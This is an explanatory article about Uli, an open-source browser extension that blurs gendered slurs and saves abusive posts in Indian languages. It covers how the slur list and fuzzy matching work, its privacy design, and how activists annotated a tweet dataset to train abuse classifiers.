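# Uli: a browser extension against online gender-based violence in Indian languages

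## Why Uli was made, and by whom

Uli is a free, open-source browser extension that blurs abusive words on web pages and lets users save abusive posts as evidence. Two Indian organisations, Tattle Civic Technologies and the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), built it with feminist activists and researchers. They launched it in 2022 for people reading Twitter (now X) in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, which includes transliterated words and switches between languages.

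Uli addresses online gender-based violence (oGBV), which includes abuse, threats, stalking and similar harm that people suffer online because of their gender or sexuality. The term covers conduct as well as words, and only a small part of this violence shows in the text of a post. In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) list trolling, sharing someone's private information without consent and repeated unwanted contact among its forms, and note that it often extends violence that happens offline.

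Social media companies deal with such posts through platform moderation. They write rules, look for breaches using software, human reviewers and user reports, and usually either remove a post for everybody or leave it up for everybody. In user-end moderation, a program hides the post on one reader's screen, but it stays on the platform for others to see. Uli works this way, and people wanted it largely because of the state of platform moderation in Indian languages.

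### Moderation in Indian languages

Tattle's *Thinking about Feminist Approaches to Technology* (2021), an early statement of the project, argued that automated moderation was generally biased towards English and could only leave content up or remove it.

DW Akademie, the media-development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives an example of the language problem. A video editor at the Indian fact-checking organisation Boomlive, who also helped to develop Uli, kept finding comments such as "Arey sweety, app uth gayi kya" (roughly, "Hey sweety, are you up yet?") under other women's selfies. She read this as stalking, since the sender wants to know when the woman wakes and whether she is at home. She reported such comments to Twitter without success. The comment contains no slur or threat, and she wondered how to explain to anyone outside India that it was harassment.

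Larger counts exist for more public targets. DW Akademie reports Amnesty International's finding that 13.8% of the tweets sent to 95 women politicians around India's 2019 general election were abusive. The Mozilla Foundation's *A community based tool to block hateful content on social media* uses a broader label for these tweets, "problematic or abusive", and counts over 10,000 of them a day between March and May of that year. The data is old and covers politicians in an election season, so it is weak evidence of what ordinary users encountered.

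The best later evidence is about Tamil. For *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology in Washington, Bhatia and Elswah (2025) surveyed 147 frequent social media users in late 2024 and interviewed 17 people, including moderators and company policy staff. Almost three quarters of the survey respondents had reported a post at least once. About 63% of those said reporting had not helped and the post had stayed up.

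The interviews partly explain why. Most of the large American companies in the study hired reviewers to work in English. Software sometimes translated posts into English before a reviewer saw them, and the reviewer might never know what the original language was. Even companies that employed Tamil speakers did not always give them Tamil posts, because they distributed work at random to keep decisions consistent across the world. The "sweety" comment was in Hindi, not Tamil, but a reviewer working under the same process would probably read it as a friendly question about somebody's morning.

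The survey's 63% figure may not hold for Tamil speakers at large. CIS itself circulated the questionnaire, the report thanks two members of Tattle, and 138 of the 147 respondents lived in India, so the figure describes people within reach of these networks and a Tamil forum on Reddit. The accounts from company staff are stronger evidence because they describe procedure from the inside. One former policy employee also recalled that, after the 2019 Easter Sunday attacks in Sri Lanka, the company deployed a hate speech classifier for the local languages and kept quiet about having it. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from missing technology and how much from a lack of interest in using it.

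### Tattle, CIS and the grant

Tattle started in 2019, building datasets and tools to respond to misinformation in India. Tattle's *Annual Report* for the year to February 2022 explains the move into abuse: the line between misinformation and hate speech had become hard to draw. CIS is a research organisation in Bangalore. The money for the pilot came from Omidyar Network India, a philanthropic funder, through a programme called the Digital Society Challenge. Tattle's share in that first year was 13,684 US dollars, about a million rupees, which is not much for a tool in three languages. (DW Akademie attributes the programme to Mozilla, apparently by confusion with a later supporter.)

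Omidyar Network India held that platforms were primarily responsible for cleaning up abuse, and funded the project because they were failing to do so at scale. It said CIS would bring together researchers and activists to compile libraries of sexist and abusive terms in several Indian languages, and Tattle would build the technology. The plan at that stage included a website as well as a browser plug-in, and users would be able to check whether a post counted as gender-based violence.

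The division of labour was less clear once work began in June 2021. In *To think of interdisciplinarity as intercurrence* (2023), Cheshta Arora, a researcher at CIS, and Tarunima Prabhakar, a co-founder of Tattle, recall that a social scientist on the team described Tattle as the project's "technical arm" and that Prabhakar objected at once. An activist who had spent over a decade in peer support for LGBTQ+ people joined after four months and insisted on the title of "applied researcher", which implied that the others were not applied researchers.

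Arora, who had recently joined the team, wanted to discuss what account of gendered violence the tool would reflect. A colleague warned that this would open a "whirlpool", and the team had a timeline to keep and a funder to answer to. By the two authors' own account, whether to build a machine-learning tool at all was never an open question. The activists the team later consulted could therefore shape the tool a good deal, but they could not choose something else in its place.

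### What activists reported in 2021

From July to October 2021 the team held interviews and focus groups over Zoom with a few dozen people, mostly activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues put the number at "over thirty". In the project's newsletter, Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2021) counts more than 50 individuals, and Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) counts nearly fifty. IT for Change's *Launching Uli*, the page for the launch event, gives over 50 "outspoken users". Perhaps the lower figure covers only the formal sessions and the higher ones include looser conversations during the first six months, but this is a guess.

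Participants most often described fatigue. The 2021 newsletter links it to posts that a person can neither ignore nor engage with. Participants kept returning to everyday abuse, while police complaints and news reports tend to record dramatic cases such as cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). Prabhakar told the Mozilla Foundation that prolonged abuse leads people to shut down and speak least on the subjects where their voices are most needed. This is why the project says it wants to "de-normalize" everyday violence.

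Participants also stressed that whether a sentence was abusive depended on who wrote it, whom it addressed and what was happening locally or globally at the time. This makes abuse hard to judge for software that reads each post by itself. Much of the abuse also came as images and video, which the team left out of the first version and hoped to address later.

Early advice favoured a simple, lightweight and adaptable tool, according to Tattle's *Designing a Tool to Chisel Away at Online Abuse* (2024). The team asked specifically for features that would keep decisions in users' hands, so that the model would not turn into what the 2021 newsletter calls a "killing machine". The team also drew on what people already did. They blocked accounts, deleted things and turned to support groups, which suggested functions that needed no machine learning. Humour, in the form of memes and counter-speech,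 came right after fatigue among the responses, and the team took this as a warning about material the tool should leave alone. It then ranked the requested features by perceived importance and by the effort required. By early 2022 the plug-in had a filter and let users archive posts and ask other people for help in responding to one.

### Hiding too much on one's own screen

Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues report that the people they interviewed were not concerned about excessive moderation. Participants found it acceptable for the model to "over" moderate some classes of speech, such as hate speech, when the purpose was to reduce harm to the person under attack. They also wanted it to catch abusive posts that platforms don't remove because the posts break no community guideline.

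The argument depends on how much harm a mistake does. A platform that wrongly removes a post cuts the writer off from the whole audience, while a filter that wrongly hides it on one reader's screen loses the writer only that reader, who chose the filter and can switch it off. Wrongful removal is also a current concern for the same communities. In Bhatia and Elswah's survey, about 57% of respondents had lost content of their own at least once, most of it political by their account. One Tamil journalist described posting a screenshot of abuse and seeing the platform take down the screenshot while the original stayed up. Stricter filtering by platforms might well lead to more such removals.

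The argument seems right about other people's speech but is weaker on the reader's own interests. The filter may wrongly hide a friend's joke or a message of support, both of which helped keep participants going. It may also correctly hide a threat that its target needs to see, to judge the danger or keep a copy for the police. Participants were also describing their tolerance for a filter that did not exist yet, and nobody had shown them what a week of over-filtered replies would be like.

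The team did not plan to use the latitude it had been given. In its January issue, Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022) set out three labels for the tweets that would train the model: whether a post was oGBV, whether it was oGBV when directed at gender and sexual minorities, and whether it was explicit or aggressive. The tool would hide only posts marked yes on all three, the "most egregious" ones. This narrow filter would leave up one of the newsletter's own examples of abuse, a sneer about a "Feminist and Victim card gang", unless annotators also found it aggressive. "Hey sweety" would very probably stay up too. The plan made sense given that a data scientist had just told the team how hard good performance would be, but it gave up much of what participants had asked for, especially hiding posts that platform rules allow.

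A more basic objection, which no filter setting can meet, is that a user-end tool leaves the post and its author in place. If someone publishes a woman's address, hiding the post from her does not protect her from strangers who have read it. The tool also shifts the work of protection to the people under attack. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), an interview study of 25 people who had flagged posts, most of them from marginalised groups, found that participants strongly believed platforms must provide ways to report. It treats the division of labour between platforms and users as unsettled. In 2023, Tattle believed that the companies' trust and safety teams, which handle moderation, should have built resources like Uli's for Indian languages, as they had for English.

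The case for user-end moderation rests mostly on how it compares with the alternatives. The Web Foundation consulted over 120 participants from 35 countries in 2020 and 2021. Several said that platform settings were too coarse to stop a pile-on (a coordinated wave of abuse), which left women to rely on ineffective reporting systems or censor themselves. A personal filter looks worth having compared with those two options, even if it removes nothing from the internet.

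### The name and the launch

For its first months the project had only a working title, "ML oGBV Tool 1.0". In spring 2022 the team asked its newsletter readers to help find a name and a look. Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2022) recounts in its March issue that a teammate suggested Uli (உளி), the Tamil word for a chisel. Tattle later explained that law, policy and social attitudes all affect the problem, and a tool can only chip away at it. The visual design drew on quilting, particularly the Kantha, a patchwork quilt that women make over months or years and hand down. The patch over each flagged word on Twitter was meant to look as if the community had stitched it there, and the logo resembles a courtyard where people gather.

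Uli was most likely launched on 28 July 2022. IT for Change, an Indian digital-rights organisation that sent a speaker, gives that date for the online launch panel on its event page. Eastern Mirror (2022), a newspaper in Nagaland, reported on 30 July that the panel had met on Thursday evening as part of the launch, and 28 July was a Thursday. Tattle's project timeline, Arora and Prabhakar, and DW Akademie also date the launch to July 2022. The team's 2023 newsletter says August, but this is most likely a mistake, as it was written nearly a year afterwards.

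## How the extension blurs slurs and saves evidence

Besides blurring words and saving posts, the first public version of Uli let users turn on tweet redaction, which hid a whole tweet if a machine-learning model classified it as abusive. The team switched this off in 2023. Several descriptions of Uli also mention a feature for asking friends for help, but its history is less clear.

### Blurring a word

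To blur slurs, the extension compares the text of the open page with the slur list, a crowdsourced list of abusive words and phrases, and replaces each match with the shaded-block character ▓. The rest of the sentence stays readable. Dave (2022), in *Uli e2e Testing*, describes the team's test of this feature, in which a script opened a tweet containing a known slur and looked for ▓ in its text. At launch the feature worked only on Twitter, and in July 2023 Tattle extended it to all websites.

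The feature doesn't use machine learning, although DW Akademie describes it that way. In *Privacy Preserving Features of Uli*, George and Duggal (2022) explain that the extension finds exact matches with regular expressions, which are search patterns for text, and approximate matches with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one word into another.

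Approximate matching is useful because people often write Hindi and Tamil in Latin letters without a fixed spelling, and because some abusers misspell slurs on purpose. Suppose the list contained "nimbu", the Hindi word for lemon, as a stand-in for a slur. "Nimbo" replaces one letter, so its distance is 1. "Neembu", an equally good transliteration, is at distance 2 because it replaces the "i" with an "e" and adds another "e". The program hides a word if its distance from a listed word is within a cut-off. George and Duggal do not give Uli's cut-off, so the table shows two possible ones.

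| Word on the page | Distance from "nimbu" | Cut-off of 1 | Cut-off of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimbu | 0 | hidden | hidden |
| nimbo (misspelling) | 1 | hidden | hidden |
| Limbu (a surname) | 1 | wrongly hidden | wrongly hidden |
| neembu (transliteration) | 2 | missed | hidden |
| nimble | 2 | left alone | wrongly hidden |
| नींबू (Hindi script) | 5 | missed | missed |

With a cut-off of 1, the filter misses "neembu" and wrongly hides Limbu, the name of a people in eastern Nepal and Sikkim. A cut-off of 2 catches "neembu" but also hides "nimble". No cut-off gets everything right, because Limbu is closer to the listed word than the genuine spelling "neembu" is. Contributors can work around this by listing "neembu" and the Hindi-script form as separate entries, which the exact search will then find, but someone has to think of each spelling first.

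Spelling also doesn't always show whether a word is a slur. Prabhakar (2022), in *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature*, notes that people in mixed-language communities use English words that sound like a Hindi or Tamil slur. If the list includes such a word, the extension hides it in innocent English sentences too, and if the list leaves it out, the extension misses the abuse. Debarati, a gender activist at the Mumbai organisation Point of View, told DW Akademie that Uli had missed some offensive comments when she tried it. It would also miss the "sweety" comment unless "sweety" were added to the list, which would hide harmless uses of the word as well.

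Prabhakar says the blurred patch is meant to interrupt unconscious scrolling and draw attention to language that people have stopped noticing, which is a little surprising in a tool for relief. A reader who sees a patch knows that a slur is there and can often guess which one. Blurring therefore protects somebody worn out by abuse less than hiding the whole post would, though it fits well with the project's aim to "de-normalize" everyday violence.

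### Why Tattle kept a word list

Tattle admitted that matching strings of text looked primitive by 2023. In *Meta Hidden Words and Uli*, George (2023) defends the method mainly because it is transparent, with no machine-learning "blackbox" behind the decision. A list is also only text, so anybody who can type, speak or write can add to it, including the people who receive the abuse. George thinks this is especially helpful in languages that researchers and platforms neglect. Creators and social media managers whom Tattle interviewed were already using this approach, typing Indian-language words by hand into Meta's "hidden words" filter.

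The transparency argument holds fully only for exact matches. If Uli hides "Limbu", the user will not find that word on the list and would need to know about edit distances to work out why. This is still much easier to understand than why a model classified a whole tweet as it did.

George concedes that a static list cannot keep up as harmless words become abusive. Prabhakar also expects that updates will always be needed, because people keep finding new ways around automated moderation.

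Better upkeep would not help with abuse that depends on repetition. In another post, *On SQRL, Stateful Systems and User-End Content Moderation*, George (2023) points out that Uli filters messages by their content and not by the sender's behaviour. If a stranger sends a woman "good morning" forty times, each message passes the filter. To catch him, the tool would have to record how often he had written to her and whether she had ever interacted with him, and George worries that collecting such records could become surveillance. Uli's privacy protections are therefore part of the reason it cannot detect this kind of harassment.

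### Compiling the slur list

According to Tattle's *AI Safety Guardrails*, a later talk, 30 researchers and activists created the first list in 2021 and 2022. For English the team also drew on Hatebase, a database of hate-speech terms. DW Akademie counted over 500 terms in 2023. (The list is separate from the Uli dataset of labelled tweets, though some descriptions use that name for both.)

From about April 2023, Tattle also asked contributors for notes on each slur, called slur metadata. *The Making of Hover-For-Metadata* (George, 2025) mentions the word's severity, its type (sexist or ableist, for example) and whether people have appropriated it. The team also hoped to record casual use between friends. Point of View and Nazariya, a queer feminist resource group, agreed to support this work.

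A second round of crowdsourcing took place in late 2023, during the annual "16 days of activism" against gender-based violence. Tattle reported over fifty new words in Malayalam and more than 300 annotations from those two weeks. Akash SS of the Citizen Digital Foundation led most of the Malayalam work. In April 2024 the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the expanded list, which had more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with metadata on their meaning, usage and severity. Tattle's talk gives a count of 630 words in the same four languages. The talk links to a file dated 21 December 2023, so 630 is probably the exact count of the list that Mozilla announced.

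Tattle's accounts describe the metadata as something for people to read, so a word that contributors mark as reclaimed presumably gets the same patch as any other. The Mozilla Foundation also wrote that the metadata helped Uli understand whether and how hate speech was taking place, which seems overstated.

Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) discusses the difficulty with the word "slut", which some feminists have reclaimed, most famously in the "slut walk" marches. If the word is on the list, the extension hides it whether it appears in an insult or an invitation to the march. Dharini Priscilla, who annotated the Tamil list, said that many Tamil slurs vary from city to city, which a single list for all Tamil speakers cannot reflect.

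Users can add words to blur for themselves, or write to Tattle with a compelling reason to remove a word from the shared list. Removing a word changes the list for everyone, so a user who doesn't mind seeing "slut" among friends has to persuade Tattle that nobody needs it hidden, or adapt the open-source list herself. A personal list of exceptions would suit her better, and it would fit the project's view that the same word can be abusive to one person and harmless to another.

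### Saving a post

While Uli is active on Twitter, a camera icon appears above every tweet. Clicking it saves a screenshot, by default to the downloads folder on the user's computer. Users who supply an email address can have saved posts emailed to them, in which case Tattle's servers also hold a copy.

The screenshots are meant as evidence for a complaint to the platform or the police. Shivani Yadav, a freelance journalist who worked on Uli's Hindi data, told DW Akademie that she particularly liked this feature because it gave users "a lot of agency". A screenshot helps most when the author deletes the post before anyone investigates. It is fairly weak proof on its own because anyone can edit an image, and an investigator might still want the platform's records. DW Akademie reports no case of the police or a platform acting on a screenshot from Uli.

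George and Duggal wanted remote archiving to build a community repository of problematic content, and told users not to treat it as a personal archive. Someone preparing a police complaint wants a private, dependable copy, so a file saved on her own machine is the better choice.

### The call to friends

George and Duggal call the early option of asking others for help "Invoke Network", a way to reach one's own network or community organisations. On 15 July 2022, about two weeks before the launch event, they wrote that they had left it out of the current version because it could be abused.

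The introductory file in the project's code repository, Tattle's *Uli*, is less clear. It lists four features and then says that, after feedback from the beta test about misuse, the team has removed "the feature" until they can build in more checks. This comes directly after the item "Invoking networks for action on abusive content", which, together with George and Duggal's post, leaves little doubt that this was the feature removed. Neither text explains the feared misuse. Perhaps testers saw that a user could start a pile-on by sending dozens of friends after a critic.

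Other descriptions continued to present the feature as available:

- The Mozilla Foundation wrote in June 2023 that users could coordinate reporting within their networks.
- Tattle's *uli* listing for Firefox still advertised "coordinating actions with your friends" in 2025.
- Tattle's *uli gizlilik ilkeleri*, the extension's privacy policy on a Turkish-language page of Mozilla's add-on site, has an entry called "Crowdsourcing Aid". Under it, a user supplies a list of email addresses, and Uli sends them the link to a tweet that needs action.
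- The Digital Public Goods Alliance (2024), which keeps a register of open-source projects that serve the United Nations' development goals, describes the same emails.

These descriptions appear to be out of date. The Alliance's account closely follows the wording of the privacy policy, so it hardly counts as separate evidence. The Firefox listing still described Uli as a tool for Twitter two years after word blurring had spread to every website. By contrast, the note about the removal was still in the repository when Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, copied the file in spring 2025. *Tech Developments on Uli-2025* (Kaustubha, 2025), a survey of Uli's features from March of that year, does not mention the call to friends. Most likely, the feature has been missing since the beta test and the public descriptions need correcting.

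### Accounts and shared contributions

Tattle let users contribute words from inside the extension with release 0.2.0, which the Firefox version history, *Cronologjie versions di uli*, dates to 27 January 2025. Users could open an account with only an email address, add slurs and metadata, and see other people's contributions on a website called Uli Community. They could also download new words to their own copy of the extension without waiting for the next release.

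According to Tattle, users can download only approved contributions. Some check like this seems necessary, because a hostile contributor could otherwise enter the name of a caste or a politician and hide it on other people's screens. The check also means that somebody, presumably at Tattle, still makes the final decision on what counts as a slur, which qualifies the claim that anyone can contribute.

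An account also stores a personal block list of words that the extension hides only for that user. Tattle had mentioned users' own lists in 2024, and saving them to an account seems to be the new part. Kaustubha adds that a user's contributions now carry over between browsers, and that Tattle might one day count them and reward people for them.

The same post describes an option called "Enable Slur Metadata", which shows what contributors have written about a listed word when the user moves the pointer over it. George traces the idea to two teachers, Dr Seema and Dr Usha, who tried an early version of Uli around October 2022. They suggested that the patches could teach people who did not realise that a word was hateful, or who were new to social media and did not know the language of trolls. The team set the idea aside for about a year, and a student named Hardik later built the feature through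 a programme for open-source contributors. It makes up for a weakness of the patch, which marks a word as bad without giving a reason, but it is less useful to someone who installed Uli to think about such words less often.

### Privacy and supported browsers

Word matching runs entirely on the user's machine. George and Duggal explain that the extension can access the text on the screen but does not send it to Tattle. Firefox asks users to let Uli access their data for all websites. Uli needs this permission to blur words everywhere, but the same permission would also let it read webmail. Users have to trust Tattle, or trust that somebody has inspected the open-source code. Saving a tweet locally also sends nothing to Tattle. Among the filters, only tweet redaction sent the text of each tweet to Tattle, because its model ran on Tattle's server. Tattle did not store the text.

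Remote archiving stores the user's email address and saved posts on Tattle's servers. Tattle encrypts the addresses. Under its privacy policy, it keeps this data indefinitely unless the user resets the account, in which case it deletes the data within a month. Uli's entry at the Digital Public Goods Alliance states that the extension collects no personally identifiable information, but then describes the stored email addresses. Tattle's *uli* listing in the Chrome Web Store correctly declares that the extension handles such information.

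The user accounts introduced in 2025 probably increased the amount of data Tattle holds. Tattle must store contributions on a server for users to see them in different browsers, and it may well store personal block lists there too. A list of words that someone cannot bear to read is sensitive, and might include an abuser's name. The privacy policy covers the abandoned feature for contacting friends but not block lists, so users cannot learn from it where these lists are stored.

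Uli runs in Chrome and in Firefox 58 or later. The latest release in both stores is 0.2.4, dated 22 May 2025, and a copy of Tattle's *uli* listing for Firefox from about a year later shows no newer one. In March 2026, Tattle announced a redesign of the website and the community platform in *What is Uli* (2026), and said it was working on access from mobile phones.

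## How activists labelled tweets to train an abuse detector

Tweet redaction, the feature that hid whole tweets, needed a machine-learning model that could detect abuse even in tweets that contained no listed slur. To train one, the team built the Uli dataset of about 23,000 tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, which activists and researchers labelled between March and July 2022. The labels cover only gendered abuse, the part of online gender-based violence that is visible in the text of a post.

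### Choosing the tweets

Arora and colleagues collected about 1.3 million public tweets from 2018 to 2021. They searched for tweets containing crowdsourced slurs and keywords, tweets by accounts known for abuse, and replies to influential women. They found the accounts by reading Twitter conversations and added data from other researchers, including an IT for Change study of trolling against Indian women in public life.

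The budget covered about 8,000 tweets per language. Most of the collected tweets were not abusive, so a random sample would have contained few useful examples. The team therefore ran existing models for detecting offensive language, misogyny and hate speech over the whole collection and averaged their scores for each tweet. An average near 0 meant that the models found no abuse, and an average near 1 meant that they were confident of it. For Hindi and for Indian English, the team then drew tweets at random from ten bands of scores:

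| Average score | Tweets from each band | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 and 0.91–1 (two bands) | 400 | 800 |
| 0.11–0.3 and 0.71–0.9 (four bands) | 800 | 3,200 |
| 0.31–0.7 (four bands) | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Half the sample came from the middle bands, where the models gave conflicting or intermediate scores. The low bands were useful too, because they could contain abuse that existing models would probably score low, such as the "sweety" comment. There were too few Tamil tweets to fill ten bands, so the team took 4,000 with scores up to 0.5 and 4,000 with higher scores.

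Because of this sampling, the share of abuse in the dataset can't be used to estimate its share on Twitter, and more of the tweets a model flags will be abusive in the dataset than in a real feed. Suppose a model flags 80% of abusive tweets and 10% of harmless ones. If 400 of 1,000 tweets are abusive, it flags 320 abusive tweets and 60 harmless ones. In a feed where only 20 of 1,000 are abusive, it flags 16 abusive tweets and 98 harmless ones.

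### Writing the guideline

Four members of the team, all of marginalised genders, spent three months labelling small batches of tweets. They began with detailed categories such as body shaming, transphobia, sarcasm and threats. In December 2021, Tattle published two tweets that the four could not agree on. One called a criminal case politically "planted", and the other was a mild remark with the hashtag #FeministMafia. The team decided that the activists who did the main labelling would have the final word.

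The activists had other work, so the task had to be short. The team reduced its categories to two questions: whether a post was gendered abuse and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. Once agreement within the team exceeded 0.3, a low threshold, it brought in the outside annotators. Each pair of annotators did two or three rounds of labelling a hundred posts and discussing their disagreements.

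Some disagreements came from misreading the guideline. Others arose because the team had replaced every user handle with a placeholder, so annotators couldn't see whom a tweet addressed and imagined a context for themselves. Tattle gives the case of a tweet that insults a man with a crude reference to a woman's anatomy. To settle at least the gender of the target, the team split the question about gendered abuse in two. (The split already appears in the January 2022 newsletter, so the paired trials either began before then or did not prompt it.)

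The annotators answered three questions about each post:

- **Undirected:** is it gendered abuse if the target is not a person of marginalised gender or sexuality?
- **Directed:** is it gendered abuse if the target is such a person?
- **Explicit:** is the language explicit or aggressive, even in jest?

These invented tweets show how the answers might differ:

| Tweet | Undirected | Directed | Explicit |
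|---|---|---|---|
| "Women can't read maps" | yes | yes | no |
| "Nobody asked for your opinion" | no | yes | no |
| "I'll kill you if you eat my last samosa" | no | no | yes |

Arora and colleagues appear to have swapped the definitions of the undirected and directed questions in their final list. Earlier in the paper, they explain that the undirected question covers outright misogyny, while the directed question more broadly covers any hate speech that becomes gendered abuse because of its target. Tattle had also explained the directed question in the broad sense in January 2022.

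The annotators' answers also suggest that the mistake is in the paper rather than in the labelling. In total, the 17 annotators counted here said yes to the directed question alone 5,956 times and to the undirected question alone 1,035 times, which is the pattern to expect if the directed question was broader. Three of them leaned the other way, so a few people may have understood the questions differently.

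For 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the dataset, at least one annotator gave different answers to the directed and undirected questions, a difference that a single question about gendered abuse would not have recorded. Of these posts, 3,094 are in Hindi, 1,622 in Tamil and 1,342 in English.

The guideline was also a compromise within the team. Arora and Prabhakar describe the collaboration as "intercurrence", a political science term for institutions with different histories and timescales that operate side by side without fitting into one order. By their account, Prabhakar, the computer scientist, did much of the explaining. Prabhakar recalls losing patience over what seemed to be basics of machine learning, then worrying about confirming the stereotype of engineers who ignore other perspectives. Arora and Prabhakar doubt that regular discussion can always resolve conflicts between disciplines.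 In this case, yes-or-no questions suited the algorithm and the deadline, and everyone else had to fit their understanding of abuse into them.

### The annotators and their work

Twenty annotators began and 16 stayed to the end, six for Hindi and five each for Tamil and English. The paper's appendix instead lists 17, perhaps because it includes people who left after doing usable work. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) gives 18. DW Akademie mentions six participants, which may be the number for a single language.

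Most of the annotators were active in gender and sexuality research or activism in India. According to Arora and colleagues, all identified as LGBTQIA+, and at least a third as Muslim or Dalit (from the castes once treated as "untouchable"). Most came from cities such as Delhi, Bangalore, Pune and Chennai, so the labels probably reflect rural users' experience less well.

The team paid annotators by the post and let them leave at any time. Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, an ethnographic study of Tattle, explain that paying by the task was meant to avoid rigid demands on people's time. However, a tweet that takes ten minutes of thought earns no more than an obvious one. Arora and colleagues do not give the rate per post. For a Hindi dataset in 2024, Tattle paid by time instead, at 1,200 rupees (about 13.50 US dollars) an hour, roughly ten times the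 usual rate in the Indian industry.

Most of the contributors Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed were satisfied with their pay and cared more about the purpose of the work. One, an assistant professor, compared the money to "a gift or a prize" and acknowledged that not everyone could see it that way. A past contributor turned down the 2024 project because they expected more pay. Interviews with participants tend to miss people who could not afford to take part.

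All the annotators except one, who asked for anonymity, are co-authors of the dataset paper. Tattle calls this principle "the visibility of labour". Such recognition is unusual for data work, which companies often treat as interchangeable.

Going by the published counts, annotators read tweets about 32,700 times in total, or roughly 1,900 times each over five months, with three questions to answer each time. They could skip questions, but Arora and colleagues describe no counselling or limit on exposure. In the 2024 project, Tattle held weekly group sessions of at most 90 minutes and offered trauma-informed therapy. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report that Tattle chose the group format partly in response to past contributors, which suggests that some had found it hard to read abuse alone.

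### How far they agreed

The finished dataset has 7,638 English, 7,714 Hindi and 7,914 Tamil posts with at least one label. Tattle later described it as over 24,000 tweets in four languages, which is close to the original target for tweets, but the dataset covers only three languages. About 80% of the posts had one annotator each. The team gave most of the others to three or more people, partly to measure how often annotators agreed.

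It used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among annotators with the amount that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label ten posts. Both say yes to two posts, both say no to six, and they differ on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Together they gave 20 answers, 6 yes and 14 no. Two of these answers drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55, although the annotators agreed on 80% of the posts.

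The table gives alpha for each question, along with the scores of two models that the team trained on the labels.

| Language | Question | Alpha | IndicBERT (macro F1) | XLM-T (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Undirected | 0.402 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| English | Directed | 0.258 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| English | Explicit | 0.350 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Undirected | 0.396 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Hindi | Directed | 0.314 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
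| Hindi | Explicit | 0.501 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Tamil | Undirected | 0.488 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | Directed | 0.411 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Tamil | Explicit | 0.721 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The 0.721 for explicit language in Tamil means that annotators disagreed 72% less than they would by chance. The 0.258 for the directed question in English means they disagreed only 26% less. If yes and no answers were as common as in the worked example, two annotators would differ on about 12 of 100 posts in the Tamil case and 33 of 100 in the English one. A common rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require at least 0.667, which only the Tamil figure for explicit language reaches.

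The directed question has the lowest alpha in all three languages, although the team introduced it to reduce ambiguity. Annotators who know the target's gender must still imagine who is speaking and what came before. Low agreement is also common in this field. For *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of abuse in conversations with AI systems, eight gender studies students reached only moderate agreement on sexism, despite their similar age and training.

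Some of the disagreement may come from individual annotators labelling inconsistently. The team accidentally sent a few posts to the same annotators more than once, and for five of those posts the answer changed every time. The higher figures for Tamil could come from the choice of posts, the annotators' backgrounds or their reading of the guideline, and Arora and colleagues do not determine which. The choice of posts seems a plausible cause to measure first, since the Tamil sample did not deliberately favour middling scores and may contain fewer borderline posts.

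### Training models on the labels

The table's last two columns show macro F1, which is based on precision and recall. For abusive tweets, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive tweets that the model flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" (abusive) and "no" (not abusive). If 20 of 100 tweets are abusive, a model that labels every tweet "no" is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44.

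IndicBERT, a model trained on text in Indian languages, scored between 0.37 and 0.44 in English, so it may have given nearly every English tweet the same label. XLM-T scored much higher, from 0.70 to 0.90, which the team attributes to its training on Twitter data.

Both models were trained on posts labelled by one annotator and tested on posts labelled by several, with the majority's answer counted as correct. This hides the disagreement that the team had taken care to record. Suppose two annotators find a tweet harmless and a third, who is Dalit, recognises a caste insult. The correct answer is then "no", and a model that gives the Dalit annotator's answer is marked wrong. XLM-T's score of 0.70 on the directed question in English therefore measures how well it predicts the majority answer among people who often disagreed. The team released each annotator's labels separately so that other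 researchers could try methods that preserve minority views.

In late 2023, Tattle ran a public competition on the dataset for ICON, an Indian conference on language processing. Vaidya and colleagues set three tasks: detect gendered abuse using only the Uli data, detect it using other datasets as well, and detect both gendered abuse and explicit language. Entrants had three weeks to build their systems, which had to cover all three languages. Nine teams registered and two submitted. One team had the best F1 scores on every task, with 0.616 on the first, 0.572 on the second, and 0.616 for abuse and 0.582 for explicit language on the third. The other team entered only the first task and scored 0.228.

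The winning system, described in *Breaking the Silence* (Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), combined two older kinds of neural network, one that picks out short word patterns and one that processes a sentence in both directions. It scored between 0.70 and 0.84 in the team's own validation runs. Adding outside data raised those scores but lowered the result on the official test. The team could not explain why, because the official score pooled all three languages. One likely reason is that the outside data was also added to the validation set, so the higher scores partly measured how well the system matched other people's definition of abuse.

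It is also unclear which question the competition tested. Vaidya and colleagues describe "label 1" as the directed question, while the dataset paper and the winners use that number for the undirected one. Anyone reusing the data would first need to check which question the number refers to.

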